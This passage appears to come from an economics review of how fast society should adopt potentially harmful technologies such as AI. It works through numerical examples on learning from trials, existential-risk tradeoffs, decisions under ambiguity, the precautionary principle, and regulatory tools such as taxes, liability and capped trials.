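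In Levy Yeyati's illustrative simulation, fast adoption leaves 83.5% of the workforce in non-routine jobs in the long run, compared with 91.5% under slow adoption. Wages in these jobs are lower at first under fast adoption, but after about 33 years they are higher than under slow adoption because fewer people are left to do the work. Looking only at long-run wages would therefore make fast adoption seem to have been good for workers.

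Welfare in the model is the value of extra output minus the costs of unemployment and of workers permanently leaving the labor force. Automation has a single best speed because going faster brings the benefits sooner, but each further increase in speed adds less. Firms automate faster than this because they don't bear the costs of overcrowded retraining or of workers who never return. Better retraining raises the best speed, so Levy Yeyati recommends investing in it before job losses peak.

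Several assumptions strengthen the case for slowing down. The result holds only if permanent exit from the workforce is sufficiently worse than unemployment. The main model also leaves out the higher wages that productivity gains could bring. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission makes the gap between the market's speed and the best speed look larger. In an extension where new kinds of work appear during the transition, the best speed is higher.

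This model has no uncertainty, so nobody adopts to learn. We can see how a penalty on fast adoption would affect a trial by taking the reversible version of the running example and subtracting half the square of the share that newly adopts in each period. This penalty roughly represents permanent exits, which withdrawing the technology can't reverse.

The optimist, with a prior of 0.30, now adopts 79% at first instead of 100%, and the pessimist, with a prior of 0.35, adopts 75%. Each loses about 0.45 in expected value, which leaves the optimist with 0.27 and the pessimist with 0.09. The cost of speed slows the two by similar amounts, but it also lowers the highest prior at which a trial is worthwhile from 0.487 to about 0.37, so many more pessimists don't adopt at all.

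### When the first signal is the disaster

If the first sign of harm is a catastrophe, nobody can use what they learn from it. Suppose that full adoption of a harmful technology leads to a disaster costing D in total, with no warning and no later decisions. Full adoption is then worth

(1 − μ)(1 + δ)b − μD.

Learning adds nothing to this value, because a policymaker who sees no disaster and learns that the technology is safe was going to keep using it anyway. If D is 10, adoption is worthwhile only for priors below 1.9/11.9, or about 0.16, so even the policymaker with a prior of 0.30 should refuse. The pessimist has no reason left to run a trial, but a sufficiently confident optimist still adopts for the benefits.

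Jones's models of extinction risk describe such a gamble. In the simple model, described earlier, society chooses how many years to run the AI. In a second model, Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also fall by half.

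| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures in the second column are small because, when γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit that even infinite consumption can't exceed. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, this puts today's utility at 6 and the upper limit at 7.

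At the model's effective discount rate of 2%, infinite consumption from today is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth without AI is already worth 325, because it also moves people towards the upper limit. Society should therefore accept a risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1%.

Longer lives are worth more because they don't run into this limit. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5%, so infinite consumption is worth 467 instead of 350, and the acceptable risk rises to 30%. In one calculation with infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce mortality, but raises it to 91% if AI does.

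These calculations take the risk as known and compare using AI with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to delay while safety research reduces the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a blog post that extends the simple model, calculates the effect of a six-month pause when AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It improves welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%.

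### When standing still is also dangerous

Jones compares AI with a world in which humanity faces no risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that existing technologies may already pose such a risk and that, if they do, faster progress can make a catastrophe less likely overall.

State risk is the risk society faces for as long as it stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from developing something new. If a stage of development carries a state risk of 0.1% a year, spending 100 years in it gives a total risk of about 9.5%, and getting through it in 50 years gives about 4.9%. Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to give up some consumption for safety. With good policy, the yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls as technology advances, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

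Transition risk, by contrast, comes from each dangerous experiment. Ten experiments with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of about 9.6%, whether society runs them over ten years or five. But if doing two a year instead of one quadruples the yearly risk, finishing in half the time doubles the total. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that rushing experiments can raise risk in this way. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk may then be finite, but is still positive as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they add that this rate "may easily be high".

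In the running example, this argument lowers the value of refusing. If refusing lowers welfare by e per period because society remains exposed to other dangers for longer, adoption is worthwhile even without learning about the technology's harms when μ is below (b + e)/d. With e at 0.2, the dividing line rises from one third to 0.40, so the policymaker whose μ is 0.35 changes from a pessimist to an optimist.

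The argument is weaker for speeding up AI in particular. The paper is about technological progress in general, so a policymaker would need to know that AI reduces existing dangers more than it adds new ones. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when acceleration itself adds enough risk.

### When less damage means less to learn

Measures that limit the damage from a technology make a trial less harmful, but they also make the trial's results less useful. Gans argues that a policymaker who expects to be good at limiting harm has less need to learn about the harm early.

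With reversible adoption, each unit adopted in the first period yields b − μd directly and δμ(d − b) through learning. For the policymaker with μ = 0.35, cutting d from 3 to 2 halves the learning gain, from 0.63 to 0.315. Gans calls harm reduction and adopting to learn substitutes because more of one leaves less reason for the other.

The same cut in d raises the direct value of a unit from −0.05 to 0.30, so the total rises slightly, from 0.58 to 0.615, and the policymaker has no reason to adopt less. The policymaker at 0.35 is now an optimist and would adopt everything even with nothing to learn. Full adoption also becomes worthwhile for more pessimistic policymakers, as the cut-off rises from 0.487 to 0.655.

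With irreversible adoption, cutting damage d from 3 to 2 raises the first trial at 0.35 from 46% to 98%. More damage makes learning more valuable at any level of adoption below 100%. In the expression for the effect of learning in Gans's 2024 draft, an extra unit of d adds 2δμ(1 − x), which is never negative. This conflicts with the draft's suggestion that greater damage can weaken the learning motive when adoption is irreversible and already high.

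Gans finds that reducing harm favors early adoption when evidence comes from tests instead of use. If tests catch half of all harmful technologies and adoption is irreversible, the policymaker at 0.35 waits for the results when d is 3. When d is 2, the expected loss from being stuck falls to 0.16 per unit, below the first-period gain of 0.30, so the policymaker should adopt everything immediately.

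Learning also becomes less useful if there is nothing to switch to. Gans's example is nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry kept using it, although other designs might have been safer or more efficient. If companies develop only one kind of AI, a regulator who discovers that it is harmful may have no good alternative. Gans therefore recommends public funding for other approaches while the main one is still spreading. Such funding matters most to pessimists, who run trials only because they might act on the results.

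### Learning from other countries' trials

A country can learn about a technology without using it if another country tries it first. The country that goes first bears the expected losses, while both get the evidence, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

Suppose that two identical countries face the two-period running example with irreversible adoption, and that both find out if harm appears in either. If one country waits, the other runs the same trial it would have run alone. At a prior of 0.35, the country running the trial expects a payoff of 0.09, while the country that waits expects 0.25. If both run trials, each runs a smaller one because the other's evidence partly replaces its own. The chance of discovering a harmful technology stays at 46%, so two countries acting separately learn no more than one would alone.

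If they wanted the best total result, one country would adopt almost completely and the other would wait.

| Prior | Trial chosen by one country for itself | Trial that is best for both | Trial country's expected value, own choice / best for both | Watching country's expected value, own choice / best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 59% | 100% | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.63 |
| 0.35 | 46% | 96% | 0.09 / −0.07 | 0.25 / 0.56 |

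Neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic country would volunteer for the larger trial without compensation. The optimistic country would still gain something from it, but the pessimistic one would be worse off than if it had refused the technology. In both cases, the country watching the trial gains enough to provide that compensation.

Keller and Rady show that when learning is continuous and adoption is reversible, adding a second country has two opposing effects. Each country is tempted to rely on the other's evidence. But when one country uses the technology for a while without observing harm, the other becomes more willing to use it, which produces further evidence for both. This second effect encourages some countries to begin a trial they would not have run alone.

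Under their formulas, with λ/r at 0.9 as in the running example, a country alone adopts if its prior is below 0.487. Two countries that cooperate should both adopt fully up to 0.583. If each decides for itself and both follow the same strategy, they adopt fully only up to 0.424, partially up to 0.543, and not at all above that. Each then starts with 23% adoption at a prior of 0.50, where a country alone would refuse, and with 64% at 0.45, where a country alone would adopt fully.

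Better monitoring doesn't solve the problem if adopters act separately. When Laiho and colleagues make the evidence from each adopter more and more precise, a planner who counts the benefit to everyone learns almost immediately. But separate adopters still learn slowly, because the prospect of excellent evidence makes each of them more inclined to wait for someone else to produce it.

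## What if the odds of harm are unknown?

A policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 35% is a pessimist because of that estimate, but a policymaker may have no single estimate. Some experts may say 20% and others 40%, and the policymaker may see no good reason to trust either group more or to average their estimates. Economists use the term *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, when someone has a range of probabilities and no view about which is likelier. Pessimism can then describe how a policymaker decides rather than what they believe, so two policymakers with the same range can make opposite choices.

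People often choose differently when they don't know the odds. *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) recounts an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, which implies that they think red is more likely than blue. Most would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green", which implies that they think blue is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a preference for known odds does, because the chance of drawing red is exactly one in three and the chance of drawing "blue or green" is exactly two in three.

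### Three rules for a range

Suppose that in the running example the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, that adoption is irreversible, and that evidence comes only from use. The policymaker can refuse the technology, or let a share x adopt it and expand if no harm appears. Expected welfare from the second plan is

0.36 + 0.76x − 0.36x² if 0.20 is correct, and

−0.18 + 0.52x − 0.72x² if 0.40 is correct.

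Whatever x is, the plan does worse at 0.40, so that is always its worst case and 0.20 its best.

Under *maxmin*, a rule for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms in 1989, the policymaker picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. If the probability of harm is 0.40, even the best trial, in which 36% of the economy adopts the technology, loses 0.09. Refusing loses nothing, so a maxmin policymaker refuses. If the range were 0.25 to 0.35 instead, they would act as if the probability were 0.35 and let 46% adopt.

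Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the worst case a weight α and the best case the remaining 1 − α. Expected welfare is linear in μ (it contains μ but no μ²), so averaging the welfare at 0.20 and 0.40 gives the same answer as averaging the two probabilities first. The policymaker therefore acts like one with a prior of

0.20 + 0.20α.

With equal weights, the weighted prior is 0.30, and the policymaker lets 59% adopt. The policymaker refuses only when α is above about 0.87, because the weighted prior then exceeds 0.375, the highest at which a trial is worthwhile.

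Under *minimax regret*, the policymaker compares each plan with the best plan for each probability, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. A bigger trial reduces the regret if 0.20 is correct and, beyond 36%, increases it if 0.40 is correct. The two are equal when

0.40 − 0.76x + 0.36x² = 0.18 − 0.52x + 0.72x²,

which gives x = 0.52 and a regret of 0.10 either way. This is slightly better than the 59% trial, which had the smallest maximum regret in the earlier table of losses.

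| Rule | First-period adoption | Value if 0.20 is correct | Value if 0.40 is correct | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 59% | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Minimax regret | 52% | 0.66 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Oddly, the minimax-regret choice depends on options the policymaker doesn't take. Suppose the policymaker would let 52% of the economy adopt in the first period, and a new law caps first-period adoption at 60%. The law still allows 52%, but it lowers the best result available if 0.20 is correct. That reduces the regret from being cautious, so the policymaker shrinks the trial to 39%. No policymaker with a single prior would run a trial that small, because the smallest worthwhile trial in this example is 41%.

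Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this kind of behaviour. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, and that robust choices depend on their context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. That seems reasonable for an individual, but a regulator would find it harder to defend in court a decision that changed because an irrelevant option was removed.

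### Where a range stops behaving like a prior

Hurwicz's rule works like a single prior here only because every plan does worst at the same end of the probability range. Suppose the technology is already in use abroad, and the policymaker can spend 0.5 on defences that prevent damage worth 2 if it is harmful. Defences are worth least when harm is least likely, so their worst case is a 20% probability of harm. With a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, the policymaker judges adoption as if the probability of harm were 35% and defences as if it were 25%, so no single prior would produce both judgements.

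The usual way to update a range of probabilities on new evidence is to apply Bayes' rule to every probability in it. If half the economy adopts the technology and no harm appears, a range of 20% to 40% becomes 11% to 25%. But if the range includes a 100% probability of harm, its upper end stays at 100%. A policymaker who starts with a range of 0% to 100%, which might seem the honest way to represent complete ignorance, still has that range after a century without any sign of harm.

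Even with a narrower range, the policymaker may abandon a sensible plan after seeing the test result. For example, the probability of harm might run from 10% to 80%, with equal Hurwicz weights and a test that catches half of all harmful technologies. Before the test, a plan to wait and adopt after a clean result is worth 0.72 at the low end of the range and −0.54 at the high end, or 0.09 on average. After a clean result, the range runs from 5% to 67%. Adopting is then worth 0.84 at the low end and −1 at the high end, or −0.08 on average, so the policymaker refuses.

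The reversal happens because the policymaker updates each estimate separately and then weights them equally again. A clean result was 95% likely if 0.10 was correct and only 60% likely if 0.80 was, so it should count in favour of the lower estimate. Equal weights ignore that evidence.

A maxmin policymaker may prefer not to have information. Suppose they know that 30% of technologies like this one are harmful, and only one period remains, so adoption is worth 0.10. A laboratory offers a free test that labels each technology red or green, but nobody knows which colour means harm. After either result, the worst case is certain harm, so the policymaker would refuse to adopt the technology. Before the test, they would therefore pay up to 0.10 not to see the result. A policymaker with a single prior would ignore the test.

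Clearer tests are still valuable when the odds of harm are unknown. Waiting for a test that catches half of all harmful technologies was worth at least 0.18 for odds of harm from 0.20 to 0.40, so a maxmin policymaker who refuses to learn from users can still have good reason to pay for laboratory work.

### Ambiguity about an irreversible investment

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) compare ambiguity with ordinary risk. In their model, a firm owns a patent and must build a factory to use it, at a cost it cannot recover. It can build now or wait one period to see whether there is a boom or a slump.

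Suppose the factory costs 100 and would earn 30 now and, next period, 160 in a boom or 60 in a slump. Money next period is worth 0.9 times as much as money today. If a boom has a 50% chance, building now is worth 30 − 100 + 0.9 × 110 = 29. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (160 − 100) = 27, because the firm would then build only in a boom. The next rows change one thing at a time.

| Case | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
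|---|---|---|---|
| Boom 160, slump 60, chance of boom 50% | 29 | 27 | build |
| More risk: boom 180, slump 40 | 29 | 36 | wait |
| More ambiguity: chance of boom between 40% and 60%, maxmin | 20 | 21.6 | wait |

More risk and more ambiguity both make the firm wait, but for different reasons. More risk makes the patent more valuable, because the firm gains from a bigger boom and can avoid a deeper slump. More ambiguity makes the patent less valuable, but reduces the value of a finished factory even more.

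Technology policy can follow the same pattern. In the earlier case where waiting reveals the truth, a policymaker whose prior probability of harm is 0.20 adopts at once and expects a payoff of 0.76. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, a maxmin policymaker assumes the worst case, 0.25, so they wait and expect a payoff of 0.675.

Nishimura and Ozaki also solve a continuous-time version in which the firm is unsure how fast profits will grow. With a discount rate of 8%, volatility of 20% and growth known to be 2%, their formulas imply that the firm should build once yearly profit reaches 12% of the factory's cost. If growth could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, the firm should wait until profit reaches 13.1% of the cost.

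The paper solves this version by restricting the ranges of beliefs that the firm can hold. Any belief in the range about the near future must combine freely with any belief in it about what comes later, a condition called strong rectangularity. A firm that works out the worst case one step at a time then gets the same answer as one that works it out all at once, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. However, meeting this condition can require enlarging the range. In the red and green example, the enlarged range would include the possibility that harm is certain whichever colour appears. The policymaker would be consistent, but only by refusing the technology from the start and ignoring the known 30%.

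Ambiguity sometimes favours acting sooner. Nishimura and Ozaki found in earlier work that it makes people stop searching for a job sooner, because accepting an offer ends the uncertainty. Adopting a new technology usually looks more like building a factory, which begins the uncertainty. But if refusing the technology would leave society exposed to existing dangers of unknown size, a maxmin policymaker might adopt it sooner.

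### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Many governments handle unknown odds with the precautionary principle, which has no universally accepted definition, according to the OECD's *The precautionary principle*. Its weak form is the Rio declaration's rule against using scientific doubt to postpone cost-effective protection. A policymaker who has one prior and maximises expected welfare already follows this rule, since they never wait for certainty before acting. The rule therefore doesn't require a range of odds or any aversion to ambiguity.

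The strong form shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. The Wingspread statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, does this without mentioning costs. Maxmin is a natural way to apply the strong form. If the probability of harm were between 0.20 and 0.40, a developer would have to bring the top of that range below 0.375 before anyone could use the product. One clean result from a test that catches half of all harmful technologies would lower it to 0.25, enough to allow a first trial in 78% of the economy.

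An even stricter version forbids an activity until science shows that it will do no damage. In the running example, this means never adopting the technology, because a harmful technology can pass any number of imperfect tests. Ten clean results would divide the odds of harm by about a thousand but still leave them above zero.

Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including refusal. If the technology in the running example is safe, refusing it forgoes benefits worth 1.9. If those benefits are medical, people die without them, and nobody can prove in advance that refusal is harmless. In practice regulators apply the principle to only one option, usually the new one, and the principle gives no basis for that choice.

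One reply, from Taleb (2014) in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, is to apply the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Forgone benefits, however large, are then outside its scope. This version helps policymakers choose if only one of the options could lead to ruin, but it doesn't settle the case of AI if, as some economists argue, slower progress could also prolong existing risks of extinction.

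Another reply is that unfamiliar options tend to turn out worse than they look. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* quotes Grant and Quiggin's 2013 argument that, if most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks underestimates the downside of the less understood option. In the running example, an expected loss of 0.1 per unit from unpleasant surprises would lower the dividing line from one third to 0.30. This explains why the new technology should carry the heavier burden, but only if surprises are mostly bad, and people also failed to foresee the benefits of many past technologies.

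*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) responds to the objection that precaution fails a cost–benefit test. The costs of stepping in early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test, often just add up, while harm in a complex system can escalate, so cost–benefit analysis can itself favour precaution. This is a good argument for the weak form, and it leaves little need for the strong form.

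The philosopher Martin Peterson also raised a more formal objection, arguing that rules which put avoiding catastrophe first conflict with other basic requirements of rational choice. Defenders replied that his results don't cover cases where the probabilities are deeply uncertain or the values can't be compared. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to both cases.

### Two kinds of mistake

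Some opponents of precaution want an innovation principle instead. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, complained that AI policies were too focused on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and would slow adoption. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles conflict only in their strong forms, which treat some losses as if no gain could make up for them. In their weak forms, both require the regulator to consider what would be lost by blocking a safe technology and by allowing a harmful one.

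Kaivanto borrows a model from signal detection theory. The regulator sees a noisy score that is higher on average for harmful technologies, and blocks any technology that scores above a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two mistakes. In the running example the ratio is

R = (1 − μ)b / (μ(d − b)).

If s is the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe technologies, measured in standard deviations, the cut-off is

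(ln R)/s + s/2.

When the evidence is worthless, s is zero, and the regulator should allow the technology if R is above 1 and block it if R is below 1. R equals 1 exactly when μ = b/d, the threshold that separates optimists from pessimists.

Better evidence widens the range of priors for which the regulator waits and monitors. Suppose a decision counts as settled in advance if the regulator would block at least 99% of safe technologies or allow at least 99% of harmful ones. The evidence then matters only for priors between about 24% and 45% when s is 0.2, compared with 3% to 89% when s is 1.

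Kaivanto concludes that people who don't trust the science behave as if s were zero, so those on either side of the line demand opposite policies and research doesn't bring them together.

The model needs only one prior and ordinary expected costs. Kaivanto suggests that consistent Bayesians would not need a precautionary principle. He sees it as a correction for scientists' usual practice of demanding the same 5% significance level, however serious the consequences of being wrong.

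He also uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products for a limited time under supervision. A small test limits the cost of a mistake, which keeps the decision in the middle range while the regulator learns. But he thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model and so nobody can estimate the two costs. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, May 2026) reported that the European Commission was still working out the details.

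### Options that science cannot price

Henry and Henry start from the range of probabilities that accepted theories give an event. They call an event scientifically unambiguous if every theory gives it the same probability, and an action unambiguous if its results depend only on such events. Their "non-precautionary" planner maximises expected utility but considers only unambiguous actions. They prove that this is suboptimal. The proof is short, as they admit, because a planner who rules out options can't do better and may do worse.

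Henry and Henry give the example of a country that burns coal. It can switch to gas, pay for research into carbon-free power, or do both. Suppose emissions have a 50% chance of doing serious damage in every climate model, but the chance that emissions are harmful and the research also succeeds is somewhere between 10% and 30%. The non-precautionary planner can value gas but ignores the research. If gas just breaks even and would still do damage worth 100, the research is worth adding at any cost below 10, even at the lowest estimate of 10%. Precaution here means investing in a new technology, and they stress that the precautionary principle doesn't always favour conservative choices.

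Their result holds for maxmin, Hurwicz's rule with any weights, and several other rules, under some technical conditions. It implies that planners must consider ambiguous options, but not which option they should choose. In the running example, a maxmin policymaker considers adoption but still refuses it.

The result also depends on what counts as business as usual, which the non-precautionary planner keeps unless science justifies a change. Henry and Henry's baseline for genetically modified crops is to let farmers plant them, so this planner, who ignores ambiguous options, never restricts the crops. If the baseline were a ban, the same planner would never lift it. For AI that companies are already selling, the choice of baseline could determine whether the planner restricts it, before anyone looked at the evidence.

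Henry and Henry did not publish the paper in a journal until 2026, when it appeared with a commentary by Jean-Marc Tallon. Tallon (2026) credits them with defining scientific knowledge independently of anyone's preferences, and suggests extending their work to decisions over time and to groups. The extension to groups may be harder. *Collective decision under ignorance* (2021) studies people who share the same range of probabilities and apply maxmin or Hurwicz's rule. If society also uses the rule, it can respect every unanimous preference only by always following one person.

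## What can a regulator do when developers are more optimistic?

In the models so far, a single policymaker chooses the level of adoption and cares about everyone it affects. In practice, companies make that choice, and a regulator can only tax them, restrict them or make them pay for damage. A company may want faster adoption than the regulator does because it bears only part of the damage, or because it thinks damage is less likely.

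In the running example, a regulator whose prior probability of harm is 0.40 values each unit of adoption at 1 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.20, so it wants no adoption if there is nothing to learn. Two hypothetical firms each collect the whole benefit. The *sheltered firm* agrees that the probability of harm is 0.40 but bears only half the damage, so it values a unit at 1 − 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.40. The *optimistic firm* bears all the damage but puts the probability at 0.20, so it values a unit at 1 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.40. Both firms adopt fully, so the regulator can't tell from their behaviour which firm is sheltered and which is optimistic.

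| Value of a unit to the firm | Sheltered firm | Optimistic firm |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Firm pays for all the damage | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Tax of 0.60 on every unit | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| No rule, after proof of harm | −0.50 | −2.00 |

Making firms pay for all the damage stops the sheltered firm but has no effect on the optimistic one, which already expected to pay. A tax of 0.60 stops both. To set it, the regulator needs to know how much damage the sheltered firm passes on to others and what the optimistic firm believes. Proof of harm also stops both firms here. It would not stop a firm that bore less than a third of the damage, because that firm would still gain from a technology it knew to be harmful.

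### Firms that bear only part of the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman study sheltered firms. Each sector has one firm, which shares society's beliefs and keeps all its output but may bear less damage than it causes. The firm follows the planner's rule for switching but counts only the damage it bears, so it switches too early when that is less than the damage to society.

In the paper's example, a firm's own damage is the square root of the damage to society, both measured as multiples of output. Where society would lose five times output, the firm expects to lose about 2.2 times. Solving the paper's equation gives an adoption date for the last sector of about year 31 instead of year 43 if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and year 40 instead of 59 if it grows at 3.8%. The safest sector adopts on time because its damage multiple is one, which makes the firm's damage equal to society's.

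Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose a platform would bear 1.1 of the 5 in damage it causes society, and a manufacturer would bear 1.9 of the 2 it causes. At 2.6% growth, the platform adopts in about year 20 and the manufacturer in year 28. The planner would have the manufacturer adopt first, in year 29, and the platform in year 43.

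A tax specific to each sector can correct both the speed and the order. As a share of the sector's output, it should equal

μλη(m − h)/(ρ − g_N),

where m is the damage to society, h is the part the firm bears, and the other symbols are as before. This is the expected loss that the firm leaves out of its calculation. In year 20 the tax would be about 59% of output for the platform and 1.5% for the manufacturer. These shares fall as quiet years lower the belief in disaster, but the technology's output keeps growing, so in money terms the tax eventually fades away only if λ is larger than g_N.

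A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order, because the firm that would bear the least damage itself still adopts first. If that order is wrong, a temporary ban on the most dangerous sectors may work better. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

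Their square-root example shows why. At 2.6% growth, the planner would not allow any sector with damage above 4 to adopt before about year 39, but firms in those sectors adopt between years 29 and 31. Banning adoption in those sectors until year 39 prevents at least eight years of premature use in each, without delaying any of them longer than the planner would. The regulator needs to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but not how much of the damage each firm bears. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this requirement realistic, since the EU's AI Act already sorts uses of AI by risk. They also find that a ban combined with a uniform tax does better than either alone.

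The analysis leaves out taxes charged after a disaster, partly because firms might not believe the regulator would collect them. By then, every firm that can stop using the technology has stopped and the others can't, so collecting the tax would no longer change what any firm does.

### Developers who expect less harm

Guerreiro and colleagues combine both causes in a model where a single developer sells licences for an algorithm that may harm the whole population. The developer suffers at most as much as one household and expects less harm than society does. It can release the algorithm to everyone at once, or try it on a limited group and decide later whether to release it more widely.

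Even an unregulated developer may want a trial if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself. The paper's example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. But a developer that expects less harm than the regulator does wants a larger trial. Suppose the chance of a clear answer equals the square root of the share of people in the trial, so that a trial of 4% of the population has a 20% chance of giving one. In the running example with reversible adoption, a regulator with a prior of 0.60 would choose a trial of 5%. A developer that bears all the damage but has a prior of 0.50 would choose 20%.

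#### Why liability and taxes fall short

Guerreiro and colleagues find that if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, making the developer liable for all the harm leads it to make the same choices as the regulator, because it expects to pay exactly what society expects to lose. A more optimistic developer expects to pay less, and one that thinks harm is impossible expects to pay nothing and always releases the technology.

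A regulator who raised damages to correct for optimism would have to adjust the increase to each firm's belief. Doubling damages would stop the optimistic firm, for which a unit would then be worth 1 − 0.20 × 6 = −0.20. But it would also stop a firm with an accurate prior of 0.25 from selling a technology worth 0.25 a unit to society.

An upfront tax on the harm the regulator expects fails when a release also produces evidence about that harm, even though the tax doesn't depend on what the developer expects to pay later. Suppose adoption is reversible, universal use would reveal any harm, and the regulator's prior probability of harm is 0.50. The regulator values full release at −0.50 in the first period and 0.45 from the later chance to use a safe technology, for a total of −0.05, so it opposes release. A developer who bears none of the harm but pays a tax of 1.50 per unit also loses 0.50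 in the first period. But if its prior probability of harm is 0.20, it expects an 80% chance of untaxed profits later, worth 0.72, so it releases the technology for an expected net gain of 0.22.

To stop this developer, the regulator must add 0.27 to the tax, the amount by which the developer overvalues the later profits. This correction depends on the developer's prior, which only the developer knows. If the regulator asks for it, a developer who falsely reports a prior of 0.50 avoids the extra tax and expects to gain 0.22, while an honest one must give up the release. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore conclude that developers would pretend to be pessimists. The best flat tax that ignores reports must suit the average developer, so it is too low for the most optimistic ones.

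Liability has another weakness if a developer can lose no more than it earned from the product. In the running example, a unit earns 1 and may do damage of 3. If the developer can pay at most 1, it breaks even at worst, so it always releases, even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk. An advance tax with the same limit can stop a harmful second-period release, but not an excessive first-period one, because the developer still hopes for later profits.

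When users know that a product may harm them, they will pay less for it, which can restrain the developer. Users who overlook the harm, such as damage to their own memory or attention, pay full price. This widens the gap between what the developer wants and what society wants, and neither kind of tax closes that gap if beliefs differ.

#### A capped trial, then approval

In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator decides the number of users directly. In the first stage, it allows full release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise caps the trial at the size it would choose itself. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

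With the cap, the regulator can reach its optimum without knowing the developer's belief. No developer in the model is more pessimistic than the regulator, so every developer wants at least as many users as the cap allows and goes exactly up to it. The cap also works when developers have limited means, because it doesn't require them to pay anything.

The earlier trial on 5% of the economy exposes nine in ten harmful technologies. If adoption is reversible and the regulator's prior is 0.40, capping the first stage at 5% and approving after a clean result is worth 0.46 to the regulator. Letting the developer release to everybody at once would be worth 0.34, even if universal use revealed every harmful technology.

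Their model has no trial stage if release is irreversible. The regulator permits full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise forbids release entirely. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so evidence from a trial can't improve a later decision. Gans's model keeps the second period, so a trial can still protect people who have not yet adopted the technology. The version without a trial fits a release that spreads by itself, such as published model weights. A trial on a company's own servers is closer to Gans's case, even if its first users can't undo their adoption.

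### Rules that hold up whatever the firm learns

The capped trial relies on results that everyone can see. But a firm developing a technology may learn things that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator may not even know what the firm could learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, *Robust Technology Regulation*) look for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm finds out. The firm and the regulator start from the same prior, but at any given belief the firm wants more development than the regulator does, for example because it bears less of the damage. Their disagreement is therefore the sheltered kind.

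A little private learning can make such a firm more dangerous. Suppose both sides put the probability of harm at 0.70, one period remains, and the firm bears half the damage. Without further information, the firm expects to lose 0.05 per unit and refuses the technology. Suppose instead that it has a weak private test that detects one harmful technology in five. The result is clean 86% of the time, which lowers the firm's estimate of the probability of harm to 0.65. The firm then expects to gain 0.02 per unit and adopts the technology, while society expects to lose 0.95. Averaged over both test results, society expects to lose 0.82 per unit, compared with zero if the firm has no test.

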